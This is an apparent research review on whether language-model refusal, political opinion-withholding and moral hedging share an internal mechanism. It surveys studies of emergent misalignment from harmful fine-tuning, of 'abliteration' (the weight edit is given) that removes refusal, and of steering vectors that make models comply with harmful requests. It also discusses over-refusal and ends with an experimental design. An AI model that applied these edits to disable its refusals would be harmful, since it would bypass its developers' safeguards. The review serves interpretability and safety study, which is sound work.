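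In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and most became broadly misaligned. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered along each one. The latent with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering against it suppressed malice in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity also separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones without error.

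One hypothesis is that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever character makes the training answers more likely, along with that character's other behaviours. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) fits this account, since vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still steered the finished chat model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity.

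Even in this case there was more than one trait. The "toxic persona" latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for satire increased factual errors. The spread also didn't require the loss of refusal training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned.

Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful data moves a model in a similar direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models, and most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8.

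Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared part before any harmful training. Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B read the same answer after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, and again after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions in each of four domains, and the sets of directions overlapped strongly between domains. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared component to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

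This is the closest thing in the literature to a caution vector whose effects cross topics, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the figures. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was no bad behaviour to generalise to other topics. Nadaf's own fine-tuning on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Finally, the injection experiment pushed the model towards recklessness, so it doesn't show that a push towards caution would produce hedging or refusals.

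### Challenges to a shared direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread depends on the training data and not on a general evil character. They rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code containing the same advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average. They then compared misalignment directions from models trained on different data, using the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3.1:

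| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

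The high cosines that Soligo and colleagues found therefore hold among datasets written as advice or chat, but not when the format changes. Removing the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

The case against a shared direction isn't conclusive. Code-format data produced less misalignment, so the directions from those models may be estimated from a weaker signal, which would lower the cosine similarities. The ablation comparison also has no random-direction control, so some of the rise could come just from disturbing the model.

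Li and colleagues also offer an alternative explanation. For 822 real user prompts, they measured the distance from the training data in the original model's activations, before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for the best layer and apparently uses averages of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation would be weaker for single prompts. On a broader set of prompts, models merely told to be evil showed almost no correlation on average (−0.08), which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil persona. But the correlations varied widely. With the evil prompt, OLMo's was −0.66, about the same as for fine-tuning.

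Other work questions how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. With lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

### Would reticence spread in the same way?

The clearest difference from emergent misalignment is how likely the model already was to give the answers in the training data. A helpful assistant is very unlikely to give bad medical advice, so fine-tuning has to change something substantial to make it likely, and changing the model's character is one way to do that. Most chat models would already give a balanced answer about abortion. As a rough illustration, the training loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. The loss is 4.6 for p = 0.01 but only 0.1 for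 p = 0.9, which leaves little to learn. Training a finished chat model on balanced answers might therefore barely change its character.

That argument doesn't apply to the stage at which developers first teach a model to be balanced. Tam's base model took sides on some political prompts, so training it towards balance had to overcome an existing tendency. But political examples are probably a small part of the training data at this stage, and the rest teaches the model to answer plainly. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found broad misalignment only when a quarter or more of the health data, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. The "toxic persona" latent became more active when only 5% was bad, well before the answers changed. A small share of reticent examples could likewise shift a trait without visibly changing answers elsewhere.

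The effect can spread even when the training data are harmless, which removes one objection to the analogy. In the dataset behind the unpopular tastes in Li and colleagues' table, the assistant professes odd preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also makes models misaligned, along nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice. But these data teach a model to state preferences of its own, which is the opposite of reticence, and the preferences are unusual enough to suggest a particular kind of speaker.

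If Li and colleagues are right, training a model to be reticent on political questions should also make it reticent on similar prompts, such as moral questions about abortion or euthanasia, but hardly change how it helps someone choose between two interview strategies. A general noncommittal trait would affect both. More hedging on moral questions would therefore fit either explanation, while more hedging on practical questions far from politics would favour a trait. Li and colleagues' account also gives little reason to expect changes in refusals of harmful requests, which are far from ordinary political questions too.

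Answer length could make such a comparison misleading, as it did in *An Emergent Mirage*. Surveying both sides usually takes more words than giving a verdict, so a model trained on such surveys might learn to write longer answers and mention more considerations on any topic. A rater could mistake this for a noncommittal character.

It would also matter whether only the assistant character had become more reticent or the model's other characters had too. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, distinguish a change in which character the assistant plays from damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart. A model should still argue forcefully when asked to write as a campaigner if only its assistant character has become more reserved. If the campaigner hedges too, the training has affected something more general than the assistant's character.

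Researchers could already look for changes in opinion-withholding in the emergent misalignment experiments. Wang and colleagues tested their models on 44 prompts, including "What are your political beliefs?", but scored an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. If a model had begun to state mainstream political views, those answers would not have counted as misaligned. Scoring the same answers for whether they state a view would show whether a broad change of character also changes opinion-withholding.

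No study appears to have built a persona vector for neutrality or evasiveness. Apart from Zeng and colleagues' assertiveness vector, the closest candidate comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which studied whether Gemma 4 31B commits to an answer or abstains. The direction for that decision was nearly orthogonal to the direction for whether the answer is correct (cosine −0.01). Steering along a direction tied to the model's verbal confidence also changed how often it abstained, even after removing the part shared with a second confidence signal. This is evidence that a model can represent committing to an answer separately from being correct, but it comes from knowledge questions, where abstaining means admitting ignorance rather than declining to take a side.

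## What else changes when a refusal or trait direction is steered?

No study appears to have steered a model towards neutrality and counted its refusals. Several have either steered other traits and counted refusals, or removed the refusal direction and checked the model's moral and political answers. A side effect in either kind of experiment has three possible explanations.

If removing the refusal direction changes a model's moral answers, there are three possible explanations. The model may also use that direction for moral judgement. In that case, removing it should change the answers much more than removing a random direction does, and removing half of it should have a smaller effect of the same kind. Another possibility is that the edit makes the model worse at most things. Edits of similar size along random directions would then do as much harm, and unrelated abilities would suffer.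 Finally, the edit may change only the model's tone, so that it agrees more readily or writes more vaguely, and this may be scored as a change of opinion. Asking about both sides of an issue, or having people read the answers, can reveal this.

### Trait vectors that change refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models along vectors for nine traits with no explicit tie to refusal, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination, opposition to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. To compute each vector, they showed a model each multiple-choice question once with the answer that expressed the trait and once with the opposite answer, then averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter. They steered in both directions at several strengths while the model answered 100 harmful requests,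 and another language model judged whether each answer complied.

Steering towards sycophancy, openness or self-awareness generally made the models comply with more harmful requests. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AIs made them comply with fewer. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50, but these come from tests in which the prompts were also worded to get past refusal. On plain harmful requests, the changes were typically below 15 points and much smaller on average:

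| Model | Average change in compliance (points) | Correlation between overlap and effect | Share of the change removed with the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | −0.95 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | −0.92 | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 | −0.82 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | −0.96 | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | −0.78 | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | −0.92 | 19% |

(The averages cover all traits and strengths and ignore the sign of the change.)

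Overlap is the cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction, which Li and colleagues computed using Arditi and colleagues' method. Models complied less when steered along trait vectors with greater overlap. In Qwen 32B, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 lowered compliance by about 3 points per unit of steering strength. The correlations were strong in all six models, although each was calculated from only nine vectors.

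Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict Raj's finding that cosine similarity barely predicts the size of cross-effects. Raj pooled every pairing of seven behaviours at seven depths, whereas Li and colleagues measured one outcome against the direction known to control it, at a layer where steering works well. Cosine similarity may predict effect sizes fairly well under those narrower conditions.

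Li and colleagues also deleted the part of each trait vector along the refusal direction before steering. On plain requests, this shrank the side effect by only 6% to 25%, whereas it should have removed the effect entirely if the overlap were the whole explanation. They suggest that refusal has more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the deleted part. The overlap may also correlate with something else that affects refusal, such as a readiness to agree. So the overlap predicts the side effect well but directly causes only a modest part of it.

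General damage to the model probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Damage should weaken a model when it is steered in either direction, but reversing the steering roughly reversed the change in compliance. Refusals of harmless requests also changed as expected in the Qwen models, falling under steering towards self-awareness and rising sharply under steering against LGBTQ rights.

The capability tests are less convincing. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models scored the same with every reported vector as without steering, so the steering may not have been active. Gemma scored 22% on a four-option knowledge test, which is below chance, so that test couldn't have revealed any damage.

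The judge could also have misclassified some answers. It was told to count harmless answers as compliance if they contain misleading information, so steering towards hallucination could raise measured compliance without weakening refusal.

None of the nine traits is opinion-withholding or moral hedging, but they include a political view, opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering towards it made the models refuse more, so steering towards a political view doesn't always reduce refusal. This may be because the models represent hostility to a group as harmful, and the vector adds some of that harm representation.

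### Moral answers without the refusal direction

Many people run "abliterated" copies of open models, in which someone has built the ablation into the weights. The usual edit replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

If r = (1, 0), this edit sets the first row of W to zero, so no layer can write anything along r. Copies of the model edited this way make it easy to test whether moral and political answers depend on the refusal direction.

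Reblitz-Richardson applied a narrower version of this edit to three models, changing only the two matrices through which a single layer writes, and tested them on 48 moral scenarios with two possible verdicts. OLMo went from 36 correct answers to 38 and Qwen from 42 to 39, and both changes were within the range that random edits produced. Llama, as described earlier, lost accuracy under the refusal edit but not under random edits, even ones twice as large, so general damage can't explain the loss. At half strength, the refusal edit lowered Llama's score by four answers, although the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. Removing a direction for the assistant's voice did not lower accuracy.

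So shared representation is the best explanation for Llama, which fits the earlier sign that its refusals draw broadly on moral content. But the full loss is only seven scenarios, with an uncertainty range of roughly three to twelve.

The effect also depends on how the direction is removed. Editing one layer's weights ended OLMo's refusals of harmful requests, but projecting the direction out of one layer's activations didn't. Of 100 harmful requests, the second method made OLMo refuse 33 it had answered and answer 17 it had refused. Random directions changed none of these decisions, so the direction does affect refusal in OLMo, though removing it doesn't always reduce refusals.

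*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) compared five steering methods in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured how each edit affected behaviours it didn't target. Removing refusal lowered accuracy on short moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted agreement with political statements by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Because the shift changes direction between models, it is poor evidence that truthfulness and politics share a representation.

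Their standard procedure discards any direction that changes the model's next-word probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a set amount. This limits severe damage but doesn't rule out smaller disturbances. Siu and colleagues describe the side effects without claiming to know their cause. Both of their tests ask the model to choose an answer, so they show which side it picks, not whether it would otherwise hedge.

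### Political opinions without the refusal direction

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two models with abliterated copies that other people had published. One is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, and the other is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, wrote or adapted 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs concern Taiwan's status, three the events of 1989, and three the status of other countries. The models answered yes or no to each statement in English and in Traditional and Simplified Chinese. The score is

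S = mean of [P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)]

so 1 means full agreement with Taiwan's side, −1 full agreement with Beijing's, and 0 no preference.

Removing refusal raised Bolt's score by only about 0.05, but the edited model was more inclined to say yes. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and the probability that it would call Taiwan part of the People's Republic of China rose from 0.42 to 0.60. This is the clearest case where asking only one of the two questions would have made a greater tendency to say yes look like a shift of opinion, in one direction or the other.

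The change was real in Qwen, whose score rose by 0.25 to 0.38 across the three scripts on the pairs about Taiwan and 1989. Before the edit, Qwen was about equally likely to agree that the army fired on civilians in 1989 and that it didn't (0.57 and 0.58 in Traditional Chinese), but afterwards it clearly favoured the first statement. The unedited model also refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, while the edited copy refused none. This supports the claim that political refusals can depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests better than Frank's conflicting results do. But the edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of at least 0.77 in every script. Removing refusals seems to have exposed a position that the model already held.

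Several things weaken the comparison. Ko confirmed which parts of the weights differ but not how the Qwen editor computed the new values, so political prompts may have contributed to the direction. The editor also stored 89 of the 144 changed matrices at higher precision, which might by itself affect the answers of a model compressed to about two bits per weight. There is no random edit to compare against. But answers about other countries hardly changed, which is evidence against the edit having damaged the model generally.

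One open question asked in Chinese whether the model supports Taiwan's independence. Both versions of Bolt mostly replied only that they are language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. They withheld an opinion by changing the subject, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop this. Ko infers that the sentence is a template learned in training. If so, it is a direct example of opinion-withholding that doesn't depend on refusal. But the evidence is eight of twelve answers to one question, and the edit only partly removed the direction from some of Bolt's matrices. Bolt also refused in just one of its 243 open answers before the edit, so these questions can't show how well the edit worked.

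### Expressions of doubt without the refusal direction

I found no evaluation that measures how often models hedge on moral questions before and after abliteration, the removal of their refusal direction. The closest I found is a stock prediction experiment in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). It tested Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and abliterated copies of both on whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in the coming week. Each model answered five times per share per week for 18 weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in all. Each answer also had to include the model's confidence and a one-sentence criticism of its own decision. The unedited models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

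| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" and "but" per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

The effect on hedging depends on which words are counted. Words of doubt became rarer in both models, which fits the idea that refusal and expressed uncertainty are related. But words that introduce an opposing consideration, which are closer to hedging as Javed and colleagues define it, became more common. The combined rate rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen. Fafuła finalized the word list after the run and treats this analysis as exploratory. The measure also covers a sentence that every answer had to include after a forced choice, so it can't show whether the edited models were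 more willing to commit.

Fafuła argues that the edit didn't merely release a suppressed attitude, because the task involved no refusals. The absence of refusals doesn't quite show this. The refusal direction could be slightly active during an ordinary answer, too weakly to cause a refusal but enough to make the wording more doubtful, as in the mild-refusal explanation of moral hedging. Measuring activations along that direction during the task would show whether this happened, but the study didn't do so.

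General damage also remains possible. The edited models still followed the required format, and Fafuła interprets their consistent rise in optimism as structure rather than damage. But an edit can preserve formatting and still skew a model's guesses, and the study included no random edit to show how much skew to expect. The opposite changes in confidence would be easier to explain as damage than as one shared representation. Fafuła also discarded a full set of Gemma answers because the edited copy's outdated conversation template garbled the instructions. Anyone who tests a downloaded copy on moral questions could have the same problem.

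### Reducing over-refusal without losing refusals

Developers who want a model to refuse fewer harmless requests need a narrower edit than full removal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding an emotional statement to the start of harmless requests raised refusals from 17% to 21% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6% to 23% in Qwen3 8B.

They trained a refusal probe and picked the 32 sparse-autoencoder latents whose directions best matched it. For each of these latents, they measured how much its activity rose on average when a request became emotional. The steering vector is the sum of the latents' directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its average rise Δzⱼ:

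v = Σⱼ Δzⱼ dⱼ

They subtracted ρv from the activations at the last token before the answer. With ρ = 1, which undoes the average shift, refusals of harmless requests fell by only 3 to 5 points. Their main results use ρ = 20 in Llama and ρ = 10 in Qwen. At those strengths, the edit is better understood as pushing the model away from refusal along a few chosen latents than as correcting for emotion.

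| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% / 0.0% | 22.9% / 0.5% |
| Ablating one refusal direction | 26.1% / 3.7% | 11.5% / 2.1% |
| Suppressing refusal words during generation | 4.7% / 31.8% | 2.6% / 18.2% |
| EmoRSS | 7.3% / 0.0% | 7.3% / 2.1% |

(In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless requests refused, and the second is the share of harmful requests answered.)

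The models largely continued to refuse harmful requests. The published percentages fit a test set of 128 harmful requests, which would mean that Qwen went from answering one to answering four. The earlier (2024) method in the third row reduced over-refusal further but lost many proper refusals. The ablation row is hard to interpret because ablation hardly changed refusals of harmful requests here, but ended nearly all of them in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. The main comparison leaves out the narrower edit's effect on a knowledge test, where Qwen's score fell from 65.0% to 61.5% and Llama's rose slightly.

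Two of the control experiments show that general damage to a model can be mistaken for a specific effect of steering. When Miao and colleagues skipped the restriction to chosen latents, Llama refused only 1.6% of harmless requests and answered no harmful ones, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what guessing would give. A model with that much damage may produce text that counts neither as a refusal nor as harmful help. In the other control, steering Llama in a random direction, by the same amount as with ρ = 1, raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 7.7%. Some of the safety loss in other steering studies, including the political steering described earlier, could come from similar general disruption.

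Their scoring may also have counted some answers as refusals. They classified the replies to 128 harmless emotional requests by whether the model really answered, and found that unedited Qwen left 18 unanswered. The refusal rates in the table imply 27 refusals, apparently on the same requests, so at least nine replies counted as refusals did answer the question. EmoRSS cut measured refusals from 27 to 10, but unanswered requests only from 18 to 9.

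The classification also includes a kind of non-answer that resembles hedging, in which the model sympathises with the user but doesn't answer the question. Someone who asks whether to lie to a dying father may well get this reply. After the edit, both models gave real answers to half of the requests they had left unanswered, but Miao and colleagues don't say how many of those had first received sympathy and how many a plain refusal. Among requests the models had already answered, steering made 9 of 30 sympathetic answers in Llama and 18 of 61 in Qwen more direct. A judge rating commitment might score those answers as firmer even if the advice were the same.

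## What experiment would show whether the three behaviours share a mechanism?

Each study so far covers one or two of the behaviours, with its own prompts, models and scoring, so the results are hard to combine. A better experiment would extract a direction for each behaviour from the same model, steer along each one, and score all three behaviours every time. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, have come closest to this experiment. They studied 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, steered along every direction that reliably changed the behaviour it was extracted for, and had another model score each answer on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. An experiment on three behaviours would need far fewer measurements but more careful prompts.

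### Prompts that differ only in the trigger

Every prompt needs a control in nearly the same words, without the feature that triggers the behaviour and with a plain answer. For example:

| Trigger | Prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | How do I get into my neighbour's email account? | How do I get into my old email account? |
| Partisan question | Should the voting age drop to 16? | Should polling stations open on time? |
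| Settled moral question | Is it wrong to lie to a dying father to get his money? | Is it possible to lie to a dying father to get his money? |
| Contested moral question | Is it wrong to lie to a dying father about a family quarrel? | Is it possible to lie to a dying father about a family quarrel? |

The settled moral questions separate moral language from moral disagreement. Let C and S be the average activations on contested and settled moral questions, and C′ and S′ the averages on their controls. The direction for moral hedging is then

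m = (C − C′) − (S − S′)

Suppose moral wording adds (2, 0) to the activations and disagreement adds (0, 1). Then C − C′ is (2, 1), S − S′ is (2, 0), and their difference m is (0, 1), which represents only the disagreement. This assumes that the two contributions add. The settled questions are also useful because a model that hedges on them is hedging out of habit.

Pairs from one template should give cleaner directions than pairs from unrelated datasets, which also differ in topic, length and style. Itai and colleagues built their abstention directions both ways, and the one-template directions changed the model's behaviour more for all three reasons for abstaining that they studied, even at low strengths. But they tested both kinds on templated prompts, which favours the one-template directions, so the experiment should also test its directions on ordinary questions from real users.

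Many candidate prompts will fail quality checks. Itai and colleagues kept 377 of 500 pairs for harm, and Son and colleagues kept 213 sets from 384 candidate pairs, so getting 200 usable pairs per trigger would take roughly 400 candidates. Son and colleagues' last check discarded sets on which any of their models behaved unexpectedly. This experiment should keep such prompts, because a partisan question that the model answers with a clear view helps separate the trigger from the behaviour.

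### Where to read the activations

At the end of the request, the activations mostly represent what the question is about. Just before the answer, they also represent what the model is about to do, as Zhao and colleagues found for refusal. The experimenter should extract a direction for each behaviour at both positions. If the three directions are similar only at the later position, that would be consistent with separate triggers leading to a shared decision. If they are similar only at the earlier position, the model may just represent all three kinds of question as sensitive.

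A contrast between partisan questions and their controls partly represents politics, even in activations taken just before the answer. A second set of directions can avoid this by comparing different answers to the same question. The model answers each question 20 times, and the experimenter subtracts the average activation over committed answers from the average over noncommittal ones. These activations have to come from the answer itself, as in persona-vector extraction, because they are identical across the 20 runs up to the end of the prompt. This cancels the topic but not differences in wording and length. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, a result that holds for both would be much more convincing than a result from either alone.

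Before comparing directions, the experiment should check that each one represents something consistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this by computing the cosine between each contrast pair's activation difference and the average difference. If the cosines are mostly near zero, the pairs have no common direction and the average means little.

### Cosines with a fair baseline

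Interpreting a cosine between the refusal and hedging directions requires a lower reference point and an upper one, which is the cosine between two versions of the same direction built from different prompts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, reports a cosine of 0.65 between two anger directions built from different speakers and 0.60 between the anger and surprise directions, so the similarity between anger and surprise was almost as high as it could be. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both directions. Shared templates could similarly inflate the cosine between refusal and hedging, so the two directions should be built from different templates.

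Self-agreement varies a lot between directions. Zeng and colleagues, who steered image generation with directions from text, found cosines of at least 0.91 between halves of the data for most of their vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for some of the vectors they built from images. A standard correction divides the measured cosine by the geometric mean of the two self-agreements:

corrected cosine = cos(r, m) / √(cos(r, r′) × cos(m, m′))

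where r′ and m′ are the versions from the other half of the prompts. If the measured cosine is 0.45 and the self-agreements are 0.60 and 0.80, the corrected value is 0.65.

The lower reference point should come from equally well-matched contrasts that are unrelated to holding back. The experimenter could use the same templates and change "father" to "mother", British spelling to American, or a polite request to a blunt one. Twenty such contrasts give 190 cosines between pairs of directions. If the cosine between the refusal and hedging directions is no higher than most of these, it is not evidence that the two behaviours share anything.

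Randomly flipping which prompt in each pair counts as positive is a weaker baseline, and it works worst for the cleanest directions. Luo and colleagues show that the flipped versions stay closest to the original when all the pairs differ along nearly the same line, because flipping a pair then only reverses the sign of its difference.

A high corrected cosine similarity would show that the model represents the behaviours similarly at one layer, but not that they affect each other. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in steering's side effects. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, whereas side effects often aren't. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering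 towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

### Probe transfer in both directions

For each behaviour, the experimenter trains a probe to separate that behaviour's prompts from their controls, then tests it on the other two behaviours. This gives six transfers, including refusal to hedging and hedging to refusal. A suitable score is the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt above a random control, which is 0.5 for guessing and doesn't depend on a cut-off. Probes trained on shuffled labels show how much of the score comes from having many dimensions and few prompts. Son and colleagues ran this check, and their probe for the component common to both kinds of refusal beat its shuffled version by about 0.45, compared with 0.11 for the type-specific component.

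Even if the probes transfer well, they might be detecting a sensitive topic rather than the model's decision about how to respond. Comparing contested moral questions that the model hedged on with similar ones it answered plainly would help distinguish these explanations. If a refusal probe detects the decision, it should score the hedged questions higher. If it scores both groups the same, it is detecting the kind of question. Even a positive result would show only that the information is present, and the model might not use it.

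### How hard to steer

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong. In Qwen3 4B, Itai and colleagues found the largest changes in abstention with little damage at a strength of 16. At 32, more than 10% of the answers collapsed, for instance into repeated words. Llama 3.2 3B needed strengths about a tenth as large, so the strength has to be set separately for each model.

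Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched their random vectors to the steering vector by how much they changed the model's output on neutral prompts. After this matching, one in twenty random vectors had at least 55% of the steering vector's average effect. Ong and colleagues did not match their random vectors this way, and those vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Unmatched random vectors are therefore probably too weak a baseline.

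The experiment should combine Luo and colleagues' matching with Ong and colleagues' method of measuring effects. Ong and colleagues found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed natural, steered at five strengths within it, and fitted a line to the scores. The slope uses all five strengths, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of one. Using the slope also guards against a problem in Joad and colleagues' results, where directions looked interchangeable at a strength that made the model refuse nearly everything.

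With 100 prompts in each of the eight sets, five strengths, and four answers per prompt at each strength, testing one direction takes 16,000 answers. Testing three behaviour directions and five control vectors would take 128,000, about as many as Ong and colleagues generated for each model. With 96 prompts per direction, Ong and colleagues could detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 on their four-point scale, and the typical significant side effect was about twice that size.

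### The transfer matrix

In the transfer matrix below, each row is a direction that the experimenter steers against. The columns are, from left to right, refusals of harmful requests, withheld political opinions and hedged answers to contested moral questions. Each cell shows by how many percentage points steering against the row's direction lowers the rate of the column's behaviour. The numbers are invented.

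| Direction steered against | One shared control | Separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 / 48 / 36 | 60 / 4 / 2 |
| Opinion-withholding | 50 / 40 / 30 | 6 / 40 / 8 |
| Moral hedging | 40 / 32 / 24 | 3 / 4 / 35 |
| Irrelevant, equally disruptive | 5 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 4 / 3 |

If the behaviours have one shared control, every direction lowers all three. The directions differ only in strength, and the behaviours only in how easily they change. If the behaviours have separate controls, each direction mostly lowers its own behaviour and affects the others about as little as an irrelevant vector does.

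Real results will be messier, and some behaviours are easier to change than others whatever the direction. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the effect of a vector in a new setting closely followed how steerable that setting was (correlations of 0.87 and 0.97), and hardly depended on how well the vector worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). *Steering Geometry* (2026), which steers models towards different human values, handles this by subtracting row and column means:

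adjusted effect = effect − row mean − column mean + overall mean

With the irrelevant row left out, the adjusted effect of the refusal direction on refusals is 60 − 48 − 50 + 40 = 2 with one shared control and 60 − 22 − 23 + 18 = 33 with separate controls. The adjusted effects show whether a direction affects its own behaviour more than the others. But with one shared control they are all close to zero, which could easily be mistaken for no transfer, so the raw effects also have to be reported.

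The behaviours could also share a decision to hold back but have separate styles for expressing it. The matrix above would then look the same as for one shared control. To tell these apart, the experimenter adds each direction while the model answers contested moral questions, then looks at the form of the noncommittal answers. In this second invented table, the figures are the percentages that are outright refusals, surveys of both sides and expressions of doubt:

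| Direction added | One shared control | Shared decision, separate styles |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 / 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Opinion-withholding | 12 / 68 / 20 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
| Moral hedging | 9 / 70 / 21 | 5 / 45 / 50 |

If the three behaviours share one control, the question determines how the model holds back, so on a moral question all three directions should make it hold back in its usual way for such questions. If they are separate styles, how it holds back depends on the direction. Joad and colleagues found some signs of this within refusals, where different directions changed the reasons the model gave.

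Length could produce a false pattern in either table. In Ong and colleagues' data, about 64% of the variation in side effects came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A direction that shortens answers could remove a survey of both sides from an answer without making the model more likely to take a position. Length itself accounted for at most 19% of their side effects, but the experimenter should still record it and check whether the results hold among answers of similar length.

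If steering against refusal reduces hedging but steering against hedging does not reduce refusal, hedging may depend partly on the refusal mechanism while refusal has other sources. Ablating each direction would provide a second matrix of transfer effects. If both matrices showed much more transfer than the irrelevant vectors produce, that would be strong evidence of a shared control mechanism.

Even then, the result would show the effects of interventions but not which parts of the model produce the behaviours. To study those parts, the experimenter could rank attention heads by how much they contribute to each direction, remove the top ten for refusal, and check whether hedging falls more than it does when ten random heads are removed. Son and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but measured the effect on activations rather than on the model's answers.

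### Grading commitment

The scoring has to distinguish answers that take a position from answers that only survey the possible positions. The nearest published standard is in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), which turns interviews with experts into rules for judging whether an answer about the news is politically neutral. A judge first classifies the prompt, then applies the rules for that type. An answer to a question about what should happen has to be balanced and not steer the reader. Refusing a request to argue one side counts as a failure of neutrality, as does presenting a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one.

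Classifying the prompt first is useful here, since a two-sided answer suits a question about the voting age but not one about cheating a dying man out of his money. The final verdict is less useful because an answer either passes or fails. Both an answer that pushes a view and an answer that refuses to engage can fail, although they are opposites in commitment. A graded scale would work better, for example:

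1. The answer gives no verdict.
2. It leans one way without settling the question.
3. It gives a verdict but presents an opposing view.
4. It gives a plain verdict.

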